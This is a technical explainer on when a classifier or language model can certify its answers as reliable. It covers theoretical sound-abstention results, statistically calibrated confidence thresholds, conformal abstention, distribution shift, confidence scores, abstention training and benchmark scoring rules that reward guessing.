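For a neural network, the natural class is the set of all functions it can compute with some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A larger network is more likely to have the true rule in its class, but the functions that fit its training examples are also more likely to disagree about new inputs. Large networks can often fit even random labels. If a network can fit all its training examples plus one new example with either label, then two settings of the weights disagree about that new input. If this holds for every new input, the agreement method has no coverage. By El-Yaniv and Wiener's theorem, no other method could then answer any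 new input with a guarantee of never being wrong, unless it made stronger assumptions about the true rule.

A small class, by contrast, may not contain the true rule. Suppose the machine parts also fail in extreme cold. The five test results still fit a single cut-off, so the model wrongly answers "works" at −60 degrees and flags the answer "definitely". Nothing in these examples reveals the error. In other cases no rule in the class fits the data, which exposes the bad assumption, but a learner cannot count on that. Li and colleagues left the case where the true rule is outside the class as an open problem.

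A single wrong label can also make the flag unsound. Suppose the true cut-off is 80 degrees and someone records the part that failed at 90 as working. The remaining cut-offs now lie between 90 and 120, so the model flags its answer "works" as "definitely" at 85 degrees, although the part would fail. The training text for language models contains many false statements, and many questions have no single right answer for a label to record. Rivest and Sloan mention that their method can tolerate a little noise, but with a weaker guarantee.

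The last difficulty is computing whether the remaining rules agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener found an efficient way to do this for linear rules without listing them. The learner adds the new input to the examples, first with the label "yes" and then with "no", and checks each time whether some linear rule still fits. If both labels are possible, it abstains. For a neural network, the same test would require deciding whether any setting of the weights fits all the training data and the new example. No efficient method for this is known for large networks in general.

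Developers can instead train ten networks and check whether they agree, but this can flag wrong answers as reliable. The ten are a tiny sample of the settings that fit the training data, so they can agree on a question where other settings differ, and the true rule may not be among them. Their agreement may be good evidence that an answer is right, but it does not prove it. Including too many rules would be safer, because it could only add unnecessary abstentions.

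### Competing with the best rule in the class

One reply is to drop the assumption that some rule in the class is always right, and require the learner only to match the best rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, showed that this is possible in theory. With noisy labels, even the best rule may get some examples wrong. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) explains that the learner therefore eliminates a rule only if its error on the examples is clearly higher than the lowest error of any rule. The learner then answers only where all the remaining rules agree. With high probability the best rule is still among them, so every answer matches the best rule's. Under certain conditions on the noise and the class, the abstention rate tends to zero as the number of examples grows.

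The flag now protects the user from errors caused by too few examples, but not from errors that every rule in the class would make. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of inputs and the model answers 80% of them, up to 6.25% of its answers could be wrong.

The exact method also requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) therefore uses an approximation based on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. In the paper's experiments, this approximation consistently did better than the method of abstaining on inputs close to the decision boundary. But the guarantee applies only to the exact method, so the evidence for the approximation is experimental.

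An imperfect best rule limits a learner even more when the questions can differ from the examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best rule errs on a share η of the examples and the same share of the questions, no learner can guarantee that errors and wrongful abstentions together stay below a constant times √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for streams with inserted inputs and arbitrary labels. The guarantee covers neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. As the stream gets longer, the rate of mistakes in excess of the best rule's tends to zero, and so does the rate of abstentions on random inputs. The learner does not need to know the distribution.

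The size of modern networks makes such guarantees hard to use, because the VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. For a class with a VC dimension *d* of one billion, bringing Goldwasser and colleagues' ε below 1% would take about 10¹⁵ labelled examples and as many questions. Their lower bound shows that some classes of this size need on the order of *d*/ε², or 10¹³, examples. Trained networks often do well with far fewer, presumably because training favours some of the rules that fit the examples over others. To turn that into a guarantee, someone would have to prove that the true rule is among the favoured ones.

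## Confidence thresholds with statistical guarantees

Developers don't need assumptions about the true rule if they accept a statistical guarantee instead of a sound flag. The usual method for language models gives each answer a confidence score, such as the probability the model assigned to it or how often the model repeats it when asked again. The developer then runs the model on a calibration set of questions with known answers and uses the results to choose a threshold. New answers that score at or above the threshold get the flag "definitely", and the rest get "maybe".

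Suppose a threshold flags 1,000 calibration answers and 10 of them are wrong. The observed selective error is 1%, but the true figure may be higher, because the calibration set might have contained unusually easy questions. The guarantee therefore includes an allowance for bad luck. For a target α and a failure allowance δ,

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration data}}[\text{selective error}\le\alpha]\ge 1-\delta.$$

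With α = 2% and δ = 5%, the procedure has at least a 95% chance, over random draws of the calibration set, of either returning a threshold with a selective error of at most 2% or finding that no threshold passes. The calibration questions and all later questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution. Poor confidence scores lower coverage but don't invalidate the guarantee.

A user can still get a wrong answer flagged "definitely" in two ways. Up to 2% of flagged answers may be wrong even when the guarantee holds, and there is a 5% chance that the calibration set was misleading and the true selective error is above 2%.

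### How much a calibration set can prove

If the developer fixes the threshold before seeing any calibration results, the calculation is the same as for a biased coin. Let *b* be the true selective error. Each of the *n* flagged calibration answers is then wrong with probability *b*, independently of the others. If *k* of them are wrong, the developer solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

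for *b*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors. Any larger value of *b* would make so good a result less likely than δ, so the solution is an upper bound on the selective error with confidence 1 − δ. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 10 errors in 1,000 flagged answers and 95% confidence, it is about 1.7%.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ, and *b* is approximately ln(1/δ)/*n*, or about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If none of 1,000 flagged answers is wrong, the selective error is therefore at most about 0.3% at that confidence level, and stricter targets need far more data.

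| Target for selective error | Flagged answers needed if none is wrong | Flagged answers needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A model that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. If its true selective error is 0.01%, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 flagged answers without a mistake. Its true selective error would have to be about 0.002% for it to have an even chance.

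For a single fixed threshold, the binomial bound is the tightest possible. Simpler formulas can be much looser. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate. With no errors in 1,000 answers, it gives a bound of 3.9%, about 13 times the binomial bound.

### Why searching for a threshold needs a correction

Developers normally try many thresholds and choose the most lenient one that meets the target, since it gives the highest coverage. But each threshold's error bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and a search tends to select thresholds for which the calibration answers happened to be right unusually often. Suppose 100 thresholds all have a true error just above the target, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. Real thresholds share most of their flagged answers, so the actual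 chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that a threshold can meet its error target on calibration data without guaranteeing that target on new questions. Their example uses a rule that picks the most lenient threshold at which the number of wrong flagged answers, plus one, is at most a target share of all flagged answers. For a target of 20% and 25 calibration questions from a distribution they constructed, they calculated exactly that the true selective error, averaged over the possible calibration sets, was 20.8%.

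The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. The chance that any of the error bounds is too low is then at most δ, by the union bound. With 100 thresholds, 1,000 flagged answers with no errors give an upper bound of 0.76% on the error rate, instead of 0.3% with a single threshold.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this penalty. The developer lists the thresholds in advance from strict to lenient, tests each with the full allowance δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select a threshold that misses the target only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. Kotte (2026) points out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that this works even if the error rate rises and falls along the list. However, the procedure may stop at the start of the list,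 because a very strict threshold may flag too few answers to pass. With a 1% target, any threshold that flags fewer than 299 calibration answers fails even if all of them are right.

*Learn then Test* (2021) provides a general framework that treats such procedures as multiple hypothesis tests. *I-CALM* (2026) applies both corrections to the confidence that language models report in words. A third option is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on another, as *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) does. The developer then does not need to correct for the search, but needs more labelled questions.

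### From the reject option to neural networks

C. K. Chow studied machines that may decline to answer in a 1957 paper on character recognition, and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. If one knows the probability that each answer is wrong, the best rule is to reject every character for which that probability is above a threshold. If an error costs $100 and a manual check costs $5, the threshold is 5%. This rule makes the fewest errors of any rule that rejects the same share of inputs.

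Nobody knows these probabilities, and a neural network's scores may be poor estimates of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore used the scores only to rank answers. Their algorithm takes a trained image classifier and runs a binary search for a threshold. At each step it computes the binomial bound at the middle of the remaining range, then moves to more lenient thresholds if the bound is below the target and to stricter ones otherwise. For 5,000 calibration images this takes 13 steps, so they divide δ by 13.

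The algorithm outputs the threshold together with its bound. Users need to look at both, because the final bound can be far above the target if the scores rank answers badly.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on three collections of labelled photographs, with δ set to 0.1%. Under "top five" scoring, an answer counts as right if the true label is among the five labels the network rates most likely.

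| Collection | Target | Coverage on test images | Selective error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, top five | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

The selective error on the test images was below the reported bound in every experiment. However, the bounds look too low for the stated 99.9% confidence. In the CIFAR-10 example, the calibration figures amount to about 31 errors in 3,900 flagged images, and the reported bound is 0.99%. Solving the binomial equation for these numbers with δ = 0.1% gives a bound of about 1.3%, or 1.5% with δ divided by 13. Guaranteeing at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence would therefore require a stricter threshold, which would lower coverage.

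### Conformal abstention

Before calibrating a language model, a developer can check whether the target is realistic. Suppose the model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and a threshold flags a share *p* of its answers. At most α*p* of all questions can then be flagged and wrong, and at most 1 − *p* can be unflagged and wrong, so μ ≤ α*p* + 1 − *p*. Rearranging gives

$$\text{abstention rate}=1-p\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

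Kotte tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found an average error rate of 80.4% on NQ Open, a set of factual questions. A model with that error rate would have to abstain on at least 78% of the questions to bring the error rate among its answers down to 10%, even if its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers perfectly.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, took a different approach to calibration. Their score comes from asking the model the same question several more times and having the model itself judge how many of the new answers match the original. If the model answers *k* of the *n* calibration questions wrongly instead of abstaining, a threshold is acceptable when

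$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The method picks the most lenient acceptable threshold. With 999 calibration questions and a 10% target, it allows up to 99 wrong answers.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new question as a wrong answer. This makes the threshold at least as strict as the one the developer would have chosen with all *n* + 1 answers known. Each of the *n* + 1 questions is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the model answers it wrongly is at most α. Making the threshold stricter can only turn wrong answers into abstentions, so it never increases *k*, and the search therefore needs no correction.

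Like Rejectron's, this guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the selective error can exceed the target. It also holds only on average over calibration sets, and a developer usually has only one. For example, the average would be 10% if one calibration set in five led to a true rate of wrong answers of 50% and the other four led to a rate of zero. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested versions that hold with 95% probability over the calibration data.

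They ran the method with Google's Gemini Pro on two datasets. TriviaQA has trivia questions with short answers. In Temporal Sequences, the model has to work out when a person could have gone somewhere, given a list of where others saw that person that day. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions from Temporal Sequences, the model answered about 88% of test questions. It got 8.2% of all test questions wrong, or about 9.3% of those it answered (the selective error).

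These figures depend on an automatic grader, which for this dataset was also a language model. In a hand check of 100 answers, the grader had accepted four wrong ones. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured rate, or about 13% here. Any statistical guarantee of this kind applies to errors as the grader counts them.

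### Confidence intervals for question answering

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) again use selective error and the binomial bound. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), an earlier method called COIN also used upper confidence bounds this way. Dong and Shinnou's score is semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies among ten sampled answers to the same question. They tested seven open-weight models on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. In each of 100 random splits, they used half the questions for calibration and half for testing.

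The table gives coverage for four of the models with the binomial bound. Where no threshold passed in some splits, the figure is an average over the remaining splits.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, 5% target | CommonsenseQA, 10% target | TriviaQA, 5% target | TriviaQA, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% (34 splits failed) | 62.3% | 23.8% (34 splits failed) | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 60.8% | 71.6% | 93.7% |
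| Vicuna-13B | 4.1% (86 splits failed) | 13.2% | 56.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.1% | 86.5% | 62.1% | 99.9% |

The choice of bound made a large difference at the strict target. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, Hoeffding's inequality yielded no acceptable threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

Dong and Shinnou prove that their method works for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by the length of the list. In their experiments, they instead try every calibration score as a threshold with the full δ, and they continue after failures. Neither their theorem nor the argument for fixed-sequence testing covers this procedure.

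The average test error was nevertheless below the target in all but two cases, and in both of those a threshold passed in very few splits. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, a threshold passed in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average selective error in those was 5.5%. For Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, a threshold passed in only one split, with an error of 5.7%. When a target can barely be met, a threshold that passes is likely to have passed by luck, which the correction is meant to prevent.

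A guarantee that accounts for the search can greatly reduce coverage. Wang and colleagues developed a method that starts from a threshold already proven safe and extends it by a limited amount. They compared it with the uncorrected rule from their counterexample by testing Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA with a 20% error target. With the uncorrected rule, the model answered 63.8% of questions with a selective error of 20.2%, slightly over the target. With the proven method, it answered only 39.0%, with an error of 10.4%. Two versions of Learn then Test had higher coverage than the proven method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so part of the lost coverage is due to the particular method.

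Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and dataset. Dong and Shinnou report that Qwen2.5-7B gets 12.5% of all TriviaQA questions wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same model was wrong about 20% of the time even among the 35% of answers it was most confident about. Different prompts and grading rules presumably explain much of this gap. Dong and Shinnou count an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6, so they may count some wrong answers as right.

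### What a distribution shift does to the error rate

A shift can't make the selective error of a sound flag rise above zero, but it can undo the calibration of a threshold. Suppose that 95% of flagged answers concern a domain where 0.5% of them are wrong, and 5% concern another domain where 10.5% are wrong. The overall selective error is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%.

If users later ask about both domains equally often, so that each supplies half the flagged answers, the selective error rises to 5.5%, perhaps with no change in coverage. A developer who tracks topics might notice the new mix of questions, but would need labelled data to measure how many flagged answers are now wrong.

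Detecting a change this large takes few labels. Among 100 randomly chosen flagged answers, the probability that four or more are wrong is about 81% when the selective error is 5.5%, but less than 2% when it is 1%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses this idea by requesting labels for a random sample of recent inputs and computing an upper bound on the current selective error from them. The bound applies only to the period the sample came from, so a system that relies on it needs a continuing supply of new labels.

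Moving a threshold to another dataset usually breaks the guarantee. Kotte studied 16 such transfers in which the model's overall error rate was above the target, and selective error exceeded the target in 14. A method that adjusts the threshold after each observed error did no better. A monitor that received the right answer to every question approved none of the 16 transfers, which was safe but gave no coverage.

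*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed specifically for deciding when to abstain under shift. Its language models choose from a list of options, as when software routes a customer's message to the right department. A separate small model estimates the risk of error from signals such as the gap between the two most likely options. Fixed-sequence testing sets a threshold for each known type of input, with 90% confidence. Inputs that look unfamiliar get the stricter of two thresholds, one calibrated on ordinary data and the other on two practice shifts.

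The guarantee assumes that new inputs of a known type are interchangeable with the calibration data for that type. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the error exceeded the target on nine shifted test sets. These included banking questions with 77 possible intents, financial news, and familiar questions with reordered or reworded options. Three training runs for each model gave 27 tests.

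| Model | Target | Coverage on shifted inputs | Average selective error | Tests over the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

At 90% confidence, at most about three of the 27 tests would be expected to exceed the target, so the system came fairly close to what it would guarantee without a shift. But the tests share questions, and five of the larger model's six failures came from the same training run, so the counts are only a rough guide. The learned risk score seems to matter more than the special treatment of unfamiliar inputs, which had little effect. When Saeed and colleagues instead set one threshold on the probability of the model's top option, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 tests.

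At a target error rate of 5%, the system abstained on all shifted inputs with the smaller model and on 98.6% with the larger one. The calibration set had too few answers to prove such a low error rate unless almost all of them were right. In one run, the strictest threshold failed its test and ended the sequence of tests, although later thresholds would have passed.

Under some shifts, there is no good threshold. On the banking and financial news questions, even the 5% of answers in which the smaller model was most confident were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

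### Guarantees on average and for each question

In the example with two domains, the average error rate for flagged answers is 1%, but someone who asks only about the second domain will find that 10.5% of them are wrong. Even before the shift, the guarantee held only for the average across both domains, so it did not limit the error rate for that person.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor gives a range, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, and the method guarantees that 95% of these ranges contain the true result. This is an average over patients, so the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they are right often enough for older ones. Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly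 the same age, history and symptoms.

Earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman had shown that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data. If features such as age and blood values vary continuously, the calibration data almost certainly contain nobody exactly like the new patient, so this patient could respond quite differently from everyone else. A method with a 95% guarantee for each individual under every possible distribution must therefore give ranges that are infinitely long on average.

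Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, in which ranges are right 95% of the time for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% overall. If at most 0.5% of all ranges are wrong, then at most 5% are wrong in any such group, even if all the errors fall within it. But ranges that are right 99.5% of the time may be too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues' main theorem shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can do substantially better than this crude solution.

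The theorem concerns ranges for numbers, but similar reasoning applies to flagged answers. Suppose someone wants a selective error of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of flagged answers. If fewer than 10% of flagged answers are wrong, one such group contains all the wrong answers plus enough right ones to reach 10%. The error in this group is ten times the overall selective error, so the overall error must be at most 0.5%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 598 calibration answers, all correct, compared with 59 for an overall limit of 5%. If the limit must hold for groups as small as one-millionth of flagged answers, it takes about 60 million.

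If every question has one right answer and the model always responds to it in the same way, each flagged answer is always right or always wrong. The selective error for each question can then be at most 5% only if no flagged answer is wrong, which means the flag is sound. No calibration set can establish soundness by sampling alone, because the binomial bound is above zero for any finite number of answers.

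A guarantee is still possible for groups defined in advance. A developer could, for example, calibrate a separate threshold for each of 50 subjects. To show with 95% confidence that the selective error is at most 1% in all 50, the developer would divide δ by 50 and need about 690 flagged answers in each subject, all of them correct, or 34,400 in total. Barber and colleagues also show that useful guarantees are possible for some infinite collections of groups, such as all sufficiently large groups of similar patients, if the collection's VC dimension is low compared with the amount of data. In both cases, someone has to decide beforehand which groups matter. If medical questions are one group and the model is unreliable only on rare diseases, the average error for medical questions can still hide those errors.

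## How well current models mark their own correct answers

A calibrated threshold can limit selective error even when the confidence score is poor, but few answers will then pass. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right. With a perfect score, a developer could flag all the right answers as reliable and none of the wrong ones. If the score were unrelated to correctness, about 40% of flagged answers would be wrong at every threshold, so the developer could meet a 5% error target only by flagging nothing.

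### Where confidence scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The score that takes the least compute averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. It measures how likely the wording was, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a model may assign a high probability to the answer being Paris but split it between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", so neither version looks certain.

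A developer can also ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and read the probability it assigns to the word "True", a score called P(True). Or the developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, though *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which such numbers were often too high.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples takes more computing. Semantic entropy, the score Dong and Shinnou used, is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of samples in each group of answers with the same meaning. Lower values mean higher confidence. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, an eight-to-two split between two meanings gives 0.50, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

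A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Training it requires graded answers, but running it adds little computation.

In trained refusal, developers reward the model for responding "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong. The finished model answers or abstains without producing a confidence score, so developers have no threshold to adjust.

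### Comparing scores at the same coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue for comparing methods at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%, so these figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer.

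If a method gives each answer a confidence score, one can flag the answers one at a time, from most to least confident, and plot selective error against coverage. For example, suppose three of five answers are right. Score A ranks them right, right, wrong, right, wrong, while score B ranks them wrong, right, right, right, wrong.

| Coverage | Selective error, score A | Selective error, score B |
|---|---|---|
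| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

Both curves end at 40% because ranking answers doesn't change them. The average height of a curve summarises the score's quality, and lower is better. It is about 20% for A and 50% for B.

A model trained to refuse gives only one point on this plot. It can be compared with a scoring method by setting the method's threshold so that both answer the same share of questions.

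### What abstention training adds

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of abstention training with a threshold on semantic entropy, using three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The most effective training, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Models trained with it had an average selective error of 26.9%. The same models without this training averaged 31.3% at the same coverage when the semantic entropy threshold decided which questions they answered. The other two kinds of training did worse than the threshold.

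TruthRL's lead could mean that it had learned when to abstain, or simply that it had learned to answer better. To separate the two, let *r*₀ be the share of all questions the original model gets wrong and *c* the coverage. Let *d* be the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong, and *g* the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of flagged answers. Then

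$$\text{selective error}=\frac{r_0}{c}-g-\frac{1-c}{c}\,d.$$

For example, suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. If it abstains on 300, including 240 it would have got wrong, it makes 160 errors in 700 answers, or 22.9%. If training also corrects a net 35 of those 700 answers, the error rate falls to 17.9%, even though the model is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

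On average, *d* was 59.5% with token probability as the score, 84.6% with semantic entropy, and 84.3% for TruthRL. Semantic entropy was therefore about as effective as the trained model for selecting which answers to withhold. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from *g*, which averaged 5.1 percentage points and is zero for a method that leaves the answers unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and put a threshold on a probe's score. This gave a lower selective error than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on average for the other two models. The two methods therefore seem roughly equal, at least for models of this size. The threshold's practical advantage is that it can be adjusted, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining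 moved its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a separate selector, using Qwen3-14B. Four variants of reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains across three training runs. The selector, trained to estimate whether a proposed answer to a question was right, did better. On TriviaQA, averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective error from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a calibrated P(True) score.

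They point out one reason such reinforcement learning can stall. The training compares several sampled responses to the same question. If the model attempts an answer in all of them, a larger penalty for attempting lowers every reward equally and leaves the comparison unchanged, so a model that never says "I don't know" gets no signal about when it should.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. They scored the decisions by macro-F1, which weighs both kinds of decision equally and has a maximum of 1. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80. Deciding by agreement among five full answers scored 0.78, so the main benefit of training was that the model needed only about 151 tokens to decide.

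Training a model to judge its own ability can also damage that ability. Yang and colleagues found that the same model's performance on the mathematics problems fell to 13% of its original level when they trained it to imitate the correct decisions directly, but stayed intact when they used reinforcement learning.

Another version, which imitated a stronger model's explanations, predicted that it could solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the true figure of 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve the problem itself. A model can therefore estimate its overall success rate accurately without being able to identify which problems it will get right. The standard for "can solve" was also lenient, requiring only one right answer in five attempts. A model with a 20% chance on each attempt would meet that standard 67% of the time,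 so a decision to solve a problem is a much weaker claim than a "definitely" on one answer.

### Wrong answers and refusals in the newest models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, scores models from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals carry no penalty, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, it reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

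By 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 43, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, on a set chosen to be hard. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 24% of its responses were wrong and 9% were neither, which would mean that about 26% of its answers were wrong when that 9% is excluded.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that were public or had become too easy and revised faulty ones, so newer results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the new version, at 79%, so its selective error is at most 21%, even if it never declined a question.

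Two other models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 4%. This rate is different from their selective error. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and on an earlier list a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A low rate can come from caution as well as knowledge, so it means little without the model's accuracy figure.

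Benchmarks like this one assume that every question has a right answer. According to Terven and colleagues, AbstentionBench also covers questions with missing information or false premises. If a model is asked which year Napoleon landed on the Moon, any year it names is wrong, even if it gives the same year every time.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common grading rules teach models to guess. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

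The calculation assumes that abstaining earns nothing and that at least one answer might be right. The broader claim, that grading explains why models still guess, also assumes that developers train and select models to do well on benchmarks graded this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

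*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

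Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score of an answer is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests for hallucination would carry little weight against the many that reward guessing.

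They also tested how the rule affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains unless it judges the two answers consistent. Their published scores imply these approximate results on SimpleQA, without any scoring rule in the question:

| Model | Coverage, one answer | Selective error, one answer | Coverage, with check | Selective error, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
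| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check made every model more reliable but reduced its accuracy over all questions, so a developer who competes on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. When there was no penalty, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining.

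A better incentive doesn't give a model the ability to tell which of its answers are wrong. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at stated thresholds of 75% and 90%, so more than 25% of their answers must have been wrong at the first threshold and more than 10% at the second. They would have scored higher by declining every question. These models had probably been trained mostly under the old incentives, and training under the new rule might change their behaviour. But Terven and colleagues trained with penalties of this kind and found no consistent gain from making the penalty depend on the stated threshold.

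Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A benchmark without one is closer to ordinary use, where the model has to judge how much an error would matter. The same penalty would not suit both a made-up expansion of an acronym and a wrong capacity limit for a lift, because the wrong limit does more harm.

OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable, since models can abstain when uncertain. This is true in the sense that an algorithm can always output "maybe". To avoid hallucinations and still answer a useful share of questions, a model must be uncertain about the answers it gets wrong.

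### Confident errors

Some wrong answers are visibly uncertain because they change when the question is repeated. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. Checking whether the answers agree would catch this error.

Kalai and colleagues predict errors of this type even if the training data contain no false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after its first stage of training. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear, and a model cannot work out a missing birthday from a pattern. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, which may no longer be true after later training.

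Checking whether a model's answers agree does not catch every error. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, but the right answer is 1. If a model gives only two different answers, both wrong, two independent samples agree at least half the time, and the check then marks a wrong answer as reliable. If the model makes the same mistake every time, comparing more samples will not reveal it.

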